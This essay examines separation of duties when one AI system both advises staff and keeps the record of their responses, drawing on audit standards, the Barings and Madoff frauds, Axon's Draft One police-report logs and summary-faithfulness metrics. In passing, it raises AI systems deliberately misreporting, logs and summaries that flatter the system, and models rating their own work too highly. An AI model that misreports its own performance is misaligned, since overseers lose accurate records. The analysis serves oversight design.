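# Separation of duties when one AI system both advises and keeps the record

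## The combined role, and the duties that auditors keep apart

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can make an error or commit fraud and then conceal it. In bookkeeping, for example, one employee approves a payment, another sends the money, a third enters it in the ledger, and a fourth compares the ledger with the bank statement. Auditors look for it in any organisation that handles money, and computer-security specialists adopted it in the 1980s.

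Many offices now use an advising system, an AI system that gives people recommendations, drafts or proposed actions to respond to. The same system often keeps the response record, which stores whether people accepted, edited, refused or ignored the advice, and uses it to write a prose account for managers. Whoever writes the only account of their own work can hide their errors or fail to see them. Bookkeepers address this problem by separating duties, but that remedy was developed for people, including people who steal, so it is less obvious how well it suits software.

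### Four steps, and who writes each

The arrangement has four steps. First, the system gives advice. Second, a person responds, usually with an act rather than words, such as a click, a rewritten paragraph or a window closed without comment. Third, either the AI model or its harness (the software that runs an AI agent, calls tools for it and usually writes its log) records the act as an entry. Fourth, at the end of the month, the system reads the entries and writes the account, a prose summary that a manager can read in a few minutes. The system or its harness therefore writes the text at three of the four steps, while the person's step may leave no text at all.

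In an invented example, an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations a month to an office's caseworkers, who accept 700, edit 200 and refuse 100. The same system logs their responses and writes the monthly report. If the log and report are accurate, the manager reads that staff accepted 70 per cent of the recommendations unchanged, and may use that figure to decide whether to renew the system's licence or whether staff can safely spend less time checking its advice.

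Now suppose that caseworkers press "accept" on 60 drafts and correct them afterwards in another program. The log then holds 760 acceptances, 140 edits and 100 refusals. The figures still add up to 1,000, and a report that follows the log exactly will give an acceptance rate of 76 per cent. Or suppose that 60 of the refusals leave no entry because the caseworkers closed the window. The log then holds 940 entries, the acceptance rate comes out at 74 per cent (700 of 940), and only someone who knows from another source that the system issued 1,000 recommendations can spot the gap. Both are self-favouring errors, meaning that they make the system's advice look better than it was. They can occur without any motive, and even a careful reader of the monthly report would miss them.

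### The four duties

Accountants commonly name four duties that different people should perform: authorising a transaction, holding the assets, recording what happened, and reconciling. Reconciliation means comparing two separately written records to find what either lacks. The risks are easiest to see when one person holds two of these duties. A cashier who also keeps the ledger can pocket £50 and enter a refund that never took place. A manager who approves payments and also holds the chequebook can pay a supplier that does not exist. A bookkeeper who reconciles their own ledger can miss a wrong line, perhaps for the same reason they got it wrong.

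The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, sets their internal control standards in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government*, known as the Green Book. The current edition (2025) takes effect with fiscal year 2026 and replaces one from 2014. The 2014 edition divided the duties slightly differently, into authorising transactions, processing and recording them, reviewing them, and handling the related assets. The stated purpose of separating them was to reduce the risk of error, misuse or fraud, and for software the mention of error matters more than the mention of fraud.

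Set against the example office, the four duties fall out as follows.

| Duty | In a payments office | In the example office |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising | A manager approves the payment | Staff accept, edit or refuse what the system drafts |
| Holding assets | A cashier keeps the money | The office keeps its money and files; the system keeps the response record |
| Recording | A bookkeeper enters the payment | The system logs each response |
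| Reconciling | Someone else compares the ledger with the bank's statement | Nobody does; the system writes the monthly report from its own entries |

The advising system originates the work, records how people received it, and produces the monthly report. It does not hold all four duties, because staff still authorise, at least while every recommendation waits for a human answer, and the system has no access to the cash box. The monthly report is used where there ought to be a reconciliation, but it can't serve as one because it draws on only one record. A bank statement is useful to an auditor because the bank wrote it without looking at the customer's ledger, and the example office has no such independent record.

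The caseworkers do not fill the gap, because each knows only their own cases, most will have forgotten them by the end of the month, and none keeps a list. A caseworker who refused nine recommendations in March has no way of learning that the log lists only four of them.

### Self-review

Even if nobody has tampered with an entry and the log is complete, the monthly report raises a problem that auditors treat separately from theft. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants' code of ethics (IESBA, 2025) lists five threats to an accountant's objectivity: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. Self-review means judging or reporting on one's own work. The code defines the threat as the risk that accountants will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement or activity, their own or a colleague's, when they rely on it for a current task. In one of the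 code's examples, which is close to this case, an accountant prepares the original data used to generate records and then gives an assurance on those records.

The code separates the self-review threat from the wish to hide an error. *Objectivity of Engagement Quality Reviewer and Other Appropriate Reviewers* sets out the code's examples, in which an accountant who discovers a significant error in their own firm's earlier work faces a self-interest threat, because they have a reason to keep quiet. The self-review threat covers an accountant who misses the error because they still hold the assumption that produced it when they check the work.

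Only the self-review half applies to an AI system without any claim about motives. In the example office, somebody or something had to decide whether a draft with two changed words counts as "accepted" or "edited". If the system counted 60 such drafts as "accepted" during the month, it builds the report on that decision, and nothing in the task prompts it to reconsider, whereas a human clerk might at least remember having hesitated.

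Accountants may review their own work in some cases, but they must identify any threat this creates, evaluate it and, if it is too large, address it. One way is to apply safeguards, which the *Code of Ethics* (2026) of ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, defines as actions that "effectively reduce threats to an acceptable level". The international code is stricter for audits of listed companies and other clients of public interest. An audit firm may not provide these clients with a non-audit service that might create a self-review threat to the audit, because the standard-setters decided that no safeguard would be enough.

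These rules are based on accountants' professional judgement and experience. The code contains no estimate of how often self-review distorts an accountant's judgement, or by how much. Experiments are needed to find out whether a language model rates its own work too highly, and the code can only help in choosing what to test.

### The computer-security versions

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned the bookkeepers' habits into a formal model for computers. They argued that military security dealt mainly with who may read a secret, whereas businesses care more about who may change a figure, and how. Their paper drew enough attention that computer scientists, auditors and government agencies met at Bentley College in Massachusetts that October to discuss it, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop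 on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

The Clark and Wilson model rests on two ideas. One is the well-formed transaction: users never alter important data directly, but only by running a program that takes the data from one valid state to another. The other is separation of duty. Clark and Wilson called the protected data constrained data items, the programs transformation procedures, and the checks that compare the data with what they ought to be integrity verification procedures. They then wrote nine rules, five on what somebody must certify and four on what the computer must enforce. These bear most directly on a system that keeps its own record:

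- The computer keeps a list of triples (*u*, *t*, *D*). User *u* may run procedure *t* on the data items *D* only if that triple is on the list.
- Somebody must certify that the list respects separation of duty, so that no user can carry out every step of a sensitive task.
- Whoever certifies a procedure, or changes the list for it, may not run it.
- Every procedure must write enough to an append-only log, one that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, for a later reader to reconstruct what it did.
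- A procedure that takes in raw input must either turn it into valid data or reject it.

In the example office, the response record is the constrained data, and the routine that writes an entry is a transformation procedure. The caseworker's click is raw input, which the routine must either classify as "accepted", "edited" or "refused", or reject. An office that follows the model may let the advising system run the routine, provided that someone else has certified it beforehand. The office breaks the model if the system also writes or adjusts the routine, or decides for itself what counts as an edit. With AI agents that write code, this can happen unintentionally. If somebody asks the system to "tidy up the logging", for example, the system ends up both running the routine and approving it.

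Clark and Wilson also distinguished between whether data agree with each other and whether they match the real world. In their example of buying goods, one person authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, another records the invoice, and another authorises payment. If one employee does all four, they can order from a fictitious company and pay it, and the books will balance although no goods came. Only checking the warehouse would reveal the fraud. The 760 acceptances in the example office are a mistake of this type, because the log is consistent with itself but the figure is wrong. An append-only log would preserve the wrong figure, and so would stronger devices such as hash chains, which make later changes to a log detectable.

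The Clark and Wilson model does not cover every sensible policy for separation of duty. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, examined a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions. It enforced a sensible policy that included separation of duty, but still failed the Clark and Wilson rules. They also described dynamic separation, in which the computer checks the history of each transaction as well as fixed job titles. An employee may then prepare some payments and approve others, but never prepare and approve the same one. The idea suits AI systems rather well. An office with two advising systems could let each one log the responses to the other's advice, but never to its own.

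Current security standards express the same idea in administrative rules. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) is a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), updated as recently as August 2025. Two of its controls apply here.

Control AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify the duties that need separating and to set access rights that keep them separate. According to the accompanying discussion, reproduced in STIGViewer's *Separation of Duties*, staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. The aim is to reduce "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion".

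Control AU-9, as given in STIGViewer's *Protection of Audit Information*, requires an organisation to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert someone when it detects any of these. NIST includes AU-9 in its baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, but AC-5 only for moderate and high. *Protection of Audit Information* also reproduces NIST's optional enhancements to AU-9. One separates privileges over audit records from other privileges, because a privileged user who is being audited could suppress or alter the evidence. Another requires two people to approve the deletion or movement of audit information, and organisations that adopt it should consider rotating the pair to make collusion less likely.

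AU-9 covers only unauthorised actions, so an advising system that has permission to write the response record does not breach the control by writing a false entry. AC-5 addresses the problem more directly, but it leaves each organisation to decide which duties need separating. An office that has never thought of advising and logging the response to advice as two duties can comply with the wording of AC-5 while the same software does both.

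### Barings and Madoff

Two financial collapses show what a combined role can conceal, and for how long.

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, failed on 26 February 1995. Nick Leeson was general manager and head trader of its futures subsidiary in Singapore. He was authorised only to conduct arbitrage, exploiting small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which his superiors regarded as close to riskless. Instead, he gambled on the direction of the Japanese markets. Clarke (1995), then Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the House of Commons that Leeson also ran the back office, which processes the paperwork of trading, and that this made the deception easier. According to the summary of the official inquiry in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), he altered the number and details of his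 transactions from the back office and hid the losses in secret accounts.

The hidden losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, yet Barings' draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million. When the bank collapsed, the losses had reached £827 million, or £927 million including the cost of closing the positions.

Barings' internal auditors recommended in 1994 that Leeson stop running the back office, but the bank did not carry this out. The subsidiary's external auditor in Singapore called its controls satisfactory. London kept sending money on request, a total of £742 million according to The Independent, without reconciling the requests to any known trading position. Managers there believed they were lending clients more than £300 million to trade with, but did not ask why those clients had put up only about £31 million in collateral.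 Clarke said that some information on the account that hid the losses had been available in London all along, but that nobody had analysed it.

The inquiry included clear segregation of duties among its five lessons for management, but it also found an almost total failure of risk controls and confusion about who supervised Leeson. His combined role let him write a false record, which went undetected for two and a half years because nobody compared it with anything else.

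Bernard Madoff's fraud lasted longer. His New York firm advised clients on investments, acted as custodian of their securities, and sent them trade confirmations and statements of what they owned. He was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money, and he confessed in December 2008. The following year, consultants made the checks that examiners at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, had failed to make. Their findings appear in the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). According to the firm's confirmations, one client fund held 35,682,300 shares in 14 large American stocks on 26 January 2005. The firm's account at the Depository Trust Corporation, the central body that records who holds which securities, contained only 90,200 shares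 of those stocks, and most of those probably belonged to a different part of the firm's business.

A single comparison with an outside record would therefore have shown that something was wrong. The SEC conducted two investigations and three examinations touching on Madoff's advisory business. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, the agency's Inspector General, Kotz (2009), told the Senate that staff never verified the trading with an independent third party. In the 2004 examination, they drafted a letter asking the securities dealers' association for trade data but did not send it because the data would take too long to review. In 1992, they sought depository records but got them from Madoff rather than the depository. Such records are weak evidence when they come from the firm itself. SEC (2009) later charged two of Madoff's programmers with writing software that generated thousands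 of pages of false trade records, including fake depository reports.

The custody rule, which governs how investment advisers look after clients' assets, changed as a result. In May 2009 the regulator proposed stricter terms, which SEC's *Post-Madoff Reforms* (2009) describes as a response to the fraud. It adopted the amendments that December, and they took effect in March 2010. Until then, an adviser could send clients their account statements itself if an accountant made a surprise check once a year. The amendments removed that option (SEC, 2010). With limited exceptions, the custodian must now send statements directly to the client at least quarterly, and an adviser who also sends statements must urge clients to compare the two. Advisers with custody of client assets generally face an annual surprise examination by an independent accountant. If the adviser or a related company is the custodian,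 an accountant subject to inspection by the US audit regulator must also report on the controls over those assets.

The SEC allowed the combination, but its amendments "impose more checks on those that wear both hats", as American Banker's *SEC Custody Rules Anti-Madoff* put it at the time. One consultant estimated that the surprise examination alone would cost $10,000 a year or more. The rule may change again, since the SEC has issued a further proposal, partly about crypto assets. PolicyRisk's *Investment Advisers Get Rule Extension for Secure Client Funds* gives 7 December 2026 as the last day for comments.

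Direct delivery of statements is the easiest part to apply in the example office. Each caseworker would receive a list of the responses that the log attributes to them, sent from a source other than the advising system. A caseworker who refused nine recommendations but finds only four refusals on the list could then report the discrepancy.

### How far the analogy holds

Separation of duties guards against error as well as fraud, so it applies to office software even if the software, unlike Leeson and Madoff, has nothing to gain by lying. In the example office, 60 edits were recorded as acceptances because a button was in the wrong place. The manager reads the same wrong figure that a fraudster might have given her, and in either case she has no way to find out. Some AI systems may turn out to misreport deliberately, which would strengthen the case for separation, but the case does not depend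 on it.

Honest errors may bias the total more when software classifies the responses than when clerks do. Twenty clerks working by hand will disagree about borderline cases, and some of their mistakes will cancel out. A single routine applies the same rule to all 1,000 recommendations, so any bias in the rule carries through to the total. This is an inference from how such software works, and only measurement could show how large the effect is in a real office.

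The Barings and Madoff cases cannot show how much risk the combination of duties adds. People remember them because they ended in ruin, and nobody has a matching list of firms in which one person traded and settled, or advised and kept custody, for decades without harm. Small organisations routinely combine duties because they lack staff, and they compensate with extra review. The custody rule takes the same approach. The failure of Barings does not by itself make an office negligent for leaving the logging to its advising system, but the office does owe its managers another way to check the figures.

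The stakes differ too. Separation in a bank protects money, and a shortfall eventually comes to light when somebody tries to withdraw the money. Barings ran out of funds, and Madoff's scheme could last only while new money covered what clients took out. If the recorded acceptance rate is false, no similar event exposes it. The harm comes from the decisions people base on it, such as reviewing the next month's advice less closely, which tends to produce more acceptances.

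Separation also fails when the separated parties work together. Clark and Wilson's guarantee holds only if the parties do not conspire, and NIST's wording for AC-5 includes the same condition. Madoff's firm had an outside auditor, David Friehling, so the duties were separate on paper, but he pleaded guilty to criminal charges over his part in the affair.

Parties can make the same error without colluding, and with AI systems this is more likely than collusion. If the example office gives the log to a second AI model that also treats a click on "accept" as the final outcome, that model will count 760 acceptances, just as the advising system did. Two models that share training data or a developer may well share such an assumption, and then their agreement is no evidence that the figure is right. The depository's record was valuable in the Madoff case because a different institution kept it,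 for a different purpose, and based it on the actual movement of shares. A second record of what caseworkers did with the advice would need a comparable source, such as the letters the office sent.

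## How a person's response becomes an entry in the record

A caseworker's click enters the response record only if the software has code to record it. The programmer, or whoever configures the product, decides which actions the code responds to, what it stores about each one, and what it stores when the caseworker does nothing. Managers seldom see these decisions, which can shift the recorded acceptance rate by several points.

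### What triggers an entry

Suppose the advising system drafts a letter. Its software could write an entry when the draft appears on the screen, when the caseworker presses "accept", when they copy the text, or when the letter leaves the office. An entry made at display counts every draft shown, including those nobody looked at. An entry made at "accept" misses anyone who closes the window instead. Of these events, sending the letter matters most to the recipient, but it usually happens in another program that the advising system cannot access.

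A usable record needs at least two entries for each recommendation, linked by a shared identifier: one when the system issues it and one when a person responds. The first entries give the total number of recommendations issued, which anyone could have used to count the 60 refusals missing from the example office's log.

The software then has to classify the recommendations that nobody answered. Suppose that in another month caseworkers accept 630 recommendations, edit 180, refuse 90 and leave 100 unanswered. They accepted 70 per cent of those they answered (630 of 900) and 63 per cent of those the system issued (630 of 1,000). If the software counts silence as acceptance after two days, it records 730 acceptances, a rate of 73 per cent. With *a* acceptances, *e* edits, *r* refusals and *s* silences, the three rates are *a*/(*a*+*e*+*r*), *a*/(*a*+*e*+*r*+*s*) and (*a*+*s*)/(*a*+*e*+*r*+*s*).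 A reader who knows *s* can convert one rate into another, but cannot work out *s* from the 730 alone because that total combines silences with actual acceptances.

If the system carries out an action unless somebody objects within two days, silence lets the action go ahead, and the record should show that. The entry should read "Carried out, no answer" rather than "Accepted", which attributes a decision to someone who may have been away.

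### The fields of an entry

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a schema that an office could start from. Every event has the same core fields: an event identifier, a timestamp, the system, the actor, the event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and a free-form field for details. Two hashes, which are short codes computed from the content, link each event to the one before it.

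Software writes the technical events. *InferenceRequestMetadata* marks a query to the model, *InferenceResponseMetadata* marks its answer, and *ServingConfigChanged* marks a change to settings such as the prompt template. People write the governance events, of which there are three types:

- An *Approval* authorises something, such as a dataset, a model version or a wider rollout.
- A *RiskWaiver* permits a departure from the standard controls, within a stated time or scope.
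- An *Attestation* is a statement about, for example, licensing or compliance with a policy.

Each governance event names the person who decided, their rationale, what the decision applies to, any constraints, and the supporting documents.

The schema has no event type for a user accepting, editing or refusing advice, although Ojewale and colleagues want the trail to link a model's outputs to later decisions so that reviewers can judge how far people relied on them. In one of their scenarios, a fictional assistant called NoteAssist drafts visit notes for doctors, and follow-up on abnormal test results starts to get worse. Investigators need to know how often doctors accepted its suggestions with minimal edits. The listed events would give them the model version, the prompt templates and the approvals, but not that count.

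An office could fill the gap with a separate event type, such as *UserResponse*. It should not reuse *Approval*, which holds a rationale and a scope that a named person wrote on purpose. A click on "accept" includes neither, so if the office logged 700 clicks a month as approvals, they would look like considered decisions.

The new event would need about six fields, and each can mislead in its own way.

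| Field | What it lets a reader check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown | What the person had in front of them | The software stores an earlier version than the one on the screen |
| Model version | Which system gave the advice | The version number stays the same while somebody changes the prompt |
| Response | Whether the person accepted, edited, refused or ignored it | Silence or a closed window falls into the wrong category |
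| Edits | What the person changed | The software compares only text in its own window |
| Time taken | Whether the person had time to read | The clock runs on through a phone call |
| Reason | Why they refused or changed it | The system filled it in, or the person picked the first item on a list |

Filling in the "advice shown" field often conflicts with privacy. Ojewale and colleagues' demonstration software stores hashes of each request and answer, with an optional short preview, to keep sensitive text out of the log. A hash can confirm that a surviving draft is the one the model produced, but nobody can rebuild a lost draft from it. The software also logs latency, which measures how long the model took to answer, not how long the person took.

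The "model version" in each entry has to cover the customization rules in force as well as the model. Axon, an American supplier of police technology, describes one such set of rules in its *Detailed Description of Use Case* for a feature called Customized Rules. The feature teaches Axon's report-writing software each agency's preferred terms and formatting, so that officers need fewer edits. If the feature works, the edit count will fall even if the drafts are no more accurate than before. Unless each entry records the rules, an auditor cannot tell whether edits fell because of the rules or because the drafts became more accurate.

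### Draft One and the missing first draft

For a long time, the software Draft One left its advice out of the record. It transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft police report with bracketed gaps for the officer to fill. The officer either discards the draft or inserts it, edits it, and types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it. They then submit the report or copy it into the department's own records system.

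In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published a review of Axon's manuals and public records from police agencies. EFF found that Axon's Draft One kept neither the first draft nor any later version. The draft disappeared when the officer closed the window, and the officer's memory was then the only way to tell their words from the AI's.

At a recorded roundtable, an Axon product manager explained the choice not to save drafts, saying "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and attorneys' offices. A colleague added that nobody makes an officer with a word processor save every draft. EFF replied that Draft One, unlike a word processor, involves two writers. The reply is convincing for the first draft, because the officer's changes to it are their response to the AI's advice. It is weaker for later versions,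 in which officers mostly revise their own writing.

The logs recorded little else, only that an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports written with Draft One. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from a few months, but only because its officers had to include a disclosure sentence, which staff could search for. Axon had better information than either agency. When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find their Draft One reports for a journalist, an Axon representative exported the data and wrote that the company tracked these reports internally.

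California's legislature responded with SB 524, which the governor signed on 10 October 2025. The enacted text, as given in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires a police agency to keep the first draft, defined as one "produced solely by artificial intelligence", for as long as it keeps the official report. Each report must name the AI program, and the officer must sign to verify that the facts are true. The agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage it drew on, but the trail doesn't have to record edits, time taken or reasons.

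The president of PORAC, a police union and lobbying group, told KVPR that an earlier version of the bill would have made agencies keep every draft, interim and final version (*New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI*, 2025). PORAC lobbied against this requirement and welcomed the narrower text. Under the compromise, auditors can still compare the first draft with the signed report, which gives them most of what they need. But they cannot see the order of the changes, so they cannot tell whether an officer corrected a sentence unprompted or only after a supervisor complained.

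### What Draft One records now

Axon has since added a setting that lets an administrator retain first drafts, according to its *Draft One User Guide* (2026), dated 18 May. The setting is off by default, which Axon says avoids storing drafts before an agency has updated its policies. The software saves only the version the officer saw before inserting it into the report, not any edited versions. The log now records when someone downloads or deletes a first draft, and when an administrator changes the retention settings. A California agency that leaves the setting off must preserve its first drafts some other way, because state law requires it to keep them. In a state without such a law, whether the first draft survives may depend on whether an administrator turned the setting on.

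Even with the switch on, the first draft doesn't clearly show which details came from the officer and which from the model. Before the software generates the draft, the officer can dictate or type extra details for the model to include. Axon logs that the officer did this but does not store what they said or typed. If a draft contains the sentence "he reached towards his waistband" and nothing in the camera's transcript matches it, the retained draft doesn't show whether the officer supplied that detail or the model invented it.

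Refusals are harder to find than acceptances. An officer who discards a draft can skip the survey that asks why. Axon's list of audit-trail entries includes none for inserting, copying or discarding a draft, so a discarded draft appears as a request with no signature after it. A partly used draft can leave the same trace, because officers whose departments use another company's records system may copy up to half the draft, 250 characters at a time, before the software prompts them to sign. An auditor who treats every unsigned request as a refusal will therefore count some partial acceptances as refusals. The usage reports that Axon (2025) announced in a customer newsletter count both the drafts generated and the reports submitted or copied, so they give a rough idea of how many drafts went unused, but not of why.

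The log entry for draft requests is better designed. By default, Draft One refuses to write reports on felonies or arrests. The log stores the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest for every request, including refused requests. A supervisor can therefore spot an officer who was refused, changed the details and tried again.

An agency's settings also determine what counts as "edited". It can require officers to change 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the words before they submit a report, or merely recommend that they do. Deleting words counts towards the total, and so does moving them without changing them. On a 400-word draft with a 10 per cent threshold, an officer could comply by moving a 40-word paragraph. A reader would then learn almost nothing from a true statement that "officers edited every draft".

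Axon has also studied officers' edits. In a June 2025 document about that analysis, it assured agencies that no employee would look at their data because "our LLM will do this for us" (Axon, 2025). This protects privacy, but it means the vendor uses a model it runs to interpret how people responded to its own drafts. Accountants would call this self-review, even if the analysis is accurate.

Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2026) argues in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a vendor could want the reports to show its own police technology in a good light, or not mention it at all. His argument is about incentives, and a single report would rarely reveal such a slant. A researcher with thousands of first drafts and the matching recordings could test for it, which is another reason to keep both.

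The California law was unchanged on 24 August 2026, when Public.Law last checked it (*Penal Code section 13663*). Utah also requires a disclaimer and an officer's certification on AI-written reports, but in EFF's comparison of the two laws, only California's requires police to keep the first draft. Prosecutors elsewhere are making their own rules. In Michigan, where several departments use Draft One, the Wayne County prosecutor was preparing a policy on police use of AI in October, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026). In Arizona, Maricopa County prosecutors emailed police agencies about disclosing AI in their narratives, Grigg (2026) reported in late November in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. A disclosure tells a defence lawyer that a machine wrote part of the report, but the lawyer still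 needs the draft to find out which part.

### Takeover requests in cars

A driver's response is easier to record because drivers respond with the steering wheel or the pedals, which sensors can measure. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car in its lane and ask the driver to take over when they reach their limits. It has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). The driver may override the system at any time, and the car must be able to stop itself if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over.

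The regulation requires a recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving. It stores a timestamped entry when the driving system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or begins its own stopping manoeuvre, and when the driver overrides the system by steering, braking or accelerating. The record therefore shows when a driver ignored a prompt, whereas the caseworker's software counts silence as consent. The regulation sets the same list of events for every manufacturer, so no carmaker can redefine what counts as a response.

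The recorder still leaves out a good deal. For example, a hand on the wheel does not prove that the driver was watching the road. A UN working party agreed that the data could help settle liability but that this was not the main aim, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects vehicle rules.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a wider UN regulation, for fully driverless systems, followed on 24 June 2026. It also requires a recorder, whose safety data must be available for oversight, according to UN News (2026). One proposal during drafting, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, would have required the recorder to store images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. Unlike a list of timestamps, the images would show what was on the road.

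Even a good recorder does little to settle a dispute if only one side can read its data. This was the problem in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over an April 2019 crash in Florida. A Tesla running its Autopilot driver-assistance software killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The car sent detailed crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes, but Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find the data. The plaintiffs' expert then recovered it from the car's computer, along with evidence that Tesla had received it. Tesla denied hiding anything on purpose. In August 2025, a Miami jury assigned the company a third of the blame and awarded about $243 million against it.

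Tesla had built the driving software and the recorder, and held the server copy of the data. The plaintiffs avoided relying on Tesla's copy only because a second one had survived in the wreck. Regulators have begun to ask in advance about access to recorded data. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* requires manufacturers to explain how to download the recorder's data and how long the car keeps it.

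### Recorded reasons in medicine

Sensors can record what a driver did, but the reason for a response has to come from the person. Hospitals have the longest experience of asking for reasons. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly, the prescribing software shows a warning, and the doctor must often give a reason to override it. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug-safety alerts. When overrides are that frequent, doctors can easily start filling in the reason box without much thought.

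In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a 2013 study of primary care, Sarah Slight and colleagues compared prescribers' reasons for overriding drug interaction alerts with patients' charts. They examined eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode these alerts most often, 496 in all. Reviewers judged about two-thirds appropriate. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the prescriber said they would monitor the patient as recommended, but the charts showed that this happened in only 43 (36 per cent). In 78 of the 496 overrides, the prescriber said the patient had already taken the two drugs together, but the reviewers found no evidence of it.

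These figures come from the doctors who overrode most often, so they probably overstate the problem among doctors in general. Some monitoring may also have gone unrecorded. Still, "will monitor" is a promise, and an entry made when the doctor clicks can't show whether the doctor kept it. Slight and colleagues found out from the chart, which doctors and laboratories had filled in for other purposes.

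When the system uses a language model, it may also supply the reason itself. A caseworker might delete a paragraph because it is false, and the software might label the edit "style preference". This error favours the system, because it records a correction as a matter of taste, and a monthly report that counts corrections will come out too low. A doctor who picks a reason carelessly still knows the real one, but the model has to infer it from the text. An entry should therefore record who supplied the reason, and the reason field should be left blank if nobody did. If 40 per cent of a month's reasons are missing, the blanks give a manager a fair idea of how often the office doesn't know why a change was made.

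### What a recorded acceptance can prove

An "accepted" entry is evidence that the software received a signal from a particular account at a particular time. It links the signal to a person only if colleagues do not share logins. Even the signal is in doubt when an AI agent's own interface logs the approval. The entry does not show that anyone read or understood the advice.

The time field can rule out a full reading but cannot confirm one. At about 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, a 400-word draft takes 100 seconds. Someone who accepts it five seconds after it appears has read perhaps 20 words, unless they had seen it before. Someone who accepts it after ten minutes may have read it twice or been doing something else.

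Some products test whether the reviewer is paying attention. Draft One can plant absurd sentences in a draft, such as one about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels", and it blocks the report until the officer removes them. An officer can find these sentences by skimming, without checking any facts about the incident. Plausible errors would make a harder test, but a missed one could end up in a criminal case.

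An officer who signs a report under SB 524 vouches for the facts, and a court can hold them responsible for that. But officers can sign without reading the report, and the software can fail to make them review it. EFF found that Axon had told the Frederick police about a bug that let officers bypass its safeguards on at least three occasions.

Edits are better evidence of reading than acceptances are. A caseworker who corrects a date of birth in the third paragraph almost certainly read that line and knew something the draft did not contain. When a caseworker accepts a draft unchanged, the record holds the same entry whether they checked every line and found nothing wrong or never scrolled down.

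## How faithful the written account is

Even if every entry in the response record is correct, the monthly report can mislead. It may contain a claim that no entry supports, or leave out something the manager needed to know. Researchers who study machine-written summaries measure these two faults separately, because a summary can have one without the other.

### Two scores for one summary

Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports every claim in a summary. To measure it, an evaluator splits the summary into single claims, so that "staff refused 100 drafts, mostly over fees" becomes one claim about the number and another about the reason. The evaluator then looks up each claim in the source:

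faithfulness = (claims in the summary that the source supports) ÷ (all claims in the summary)

An omission is something in the source that the summary leaves out. To measure omissions, the evaluator starts from the source, lists the facts that a good summary ought to contain, and looks for each one in the summary:

omission rate = (listed facts missing from the summary) ÷ (all listed facts)

Many papers report completeness instead, which is one minus the omission rate.

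Suppose the caseworkers in the example office raised ten different objections across their 100 refusals, including that the drafts are too long and that they cite a repealed rule. The monthly report reads: "Caseworkers accepted 700 of 1,000 recommendations, edited 200 and refused 100. Some found the drafts too long." All four claims in the report are true, so its faithfulness is 100 per cent. It mentions only one of the ten objections, so its omission rate for objections is 90 per cent. The manager will probably ask for shorter drafts, and the office will go on citing the repealed rule.

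The omission rate depends heavily on who draws up the list of facts. If the evaluator adds the three totals to the ten objections, the same report omits nine of 13 facts, and the rate falls to 69 per cent. If the advising system draws up the list and overlooks the same nine objections, the rate is zero.

FactCC (Kryscinski et al., 2020) checks whether a summary is consistent with its source and marks the passages that conflict. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a text into small claims and checks each against a chosen knowledge source, and newer methods do much the same.

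Language models now split texts into claims, and they do it well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 texts. They found that one claim misstated its text and that the model had missed three others.

It is hard to decide how finely to split a text into claims. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), one model extracted about 14 claims per article on average and another about 22 from the same articles. A summary tends to score higher on completeness against a short list of broad claims than against a long list of narrow ones, so two completeness scores are comparable only if the same model made both lists. The models in that study also rated their own summaries higher than other models did, which is a reason not to let the writer of a report score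 it.

### What recent models score

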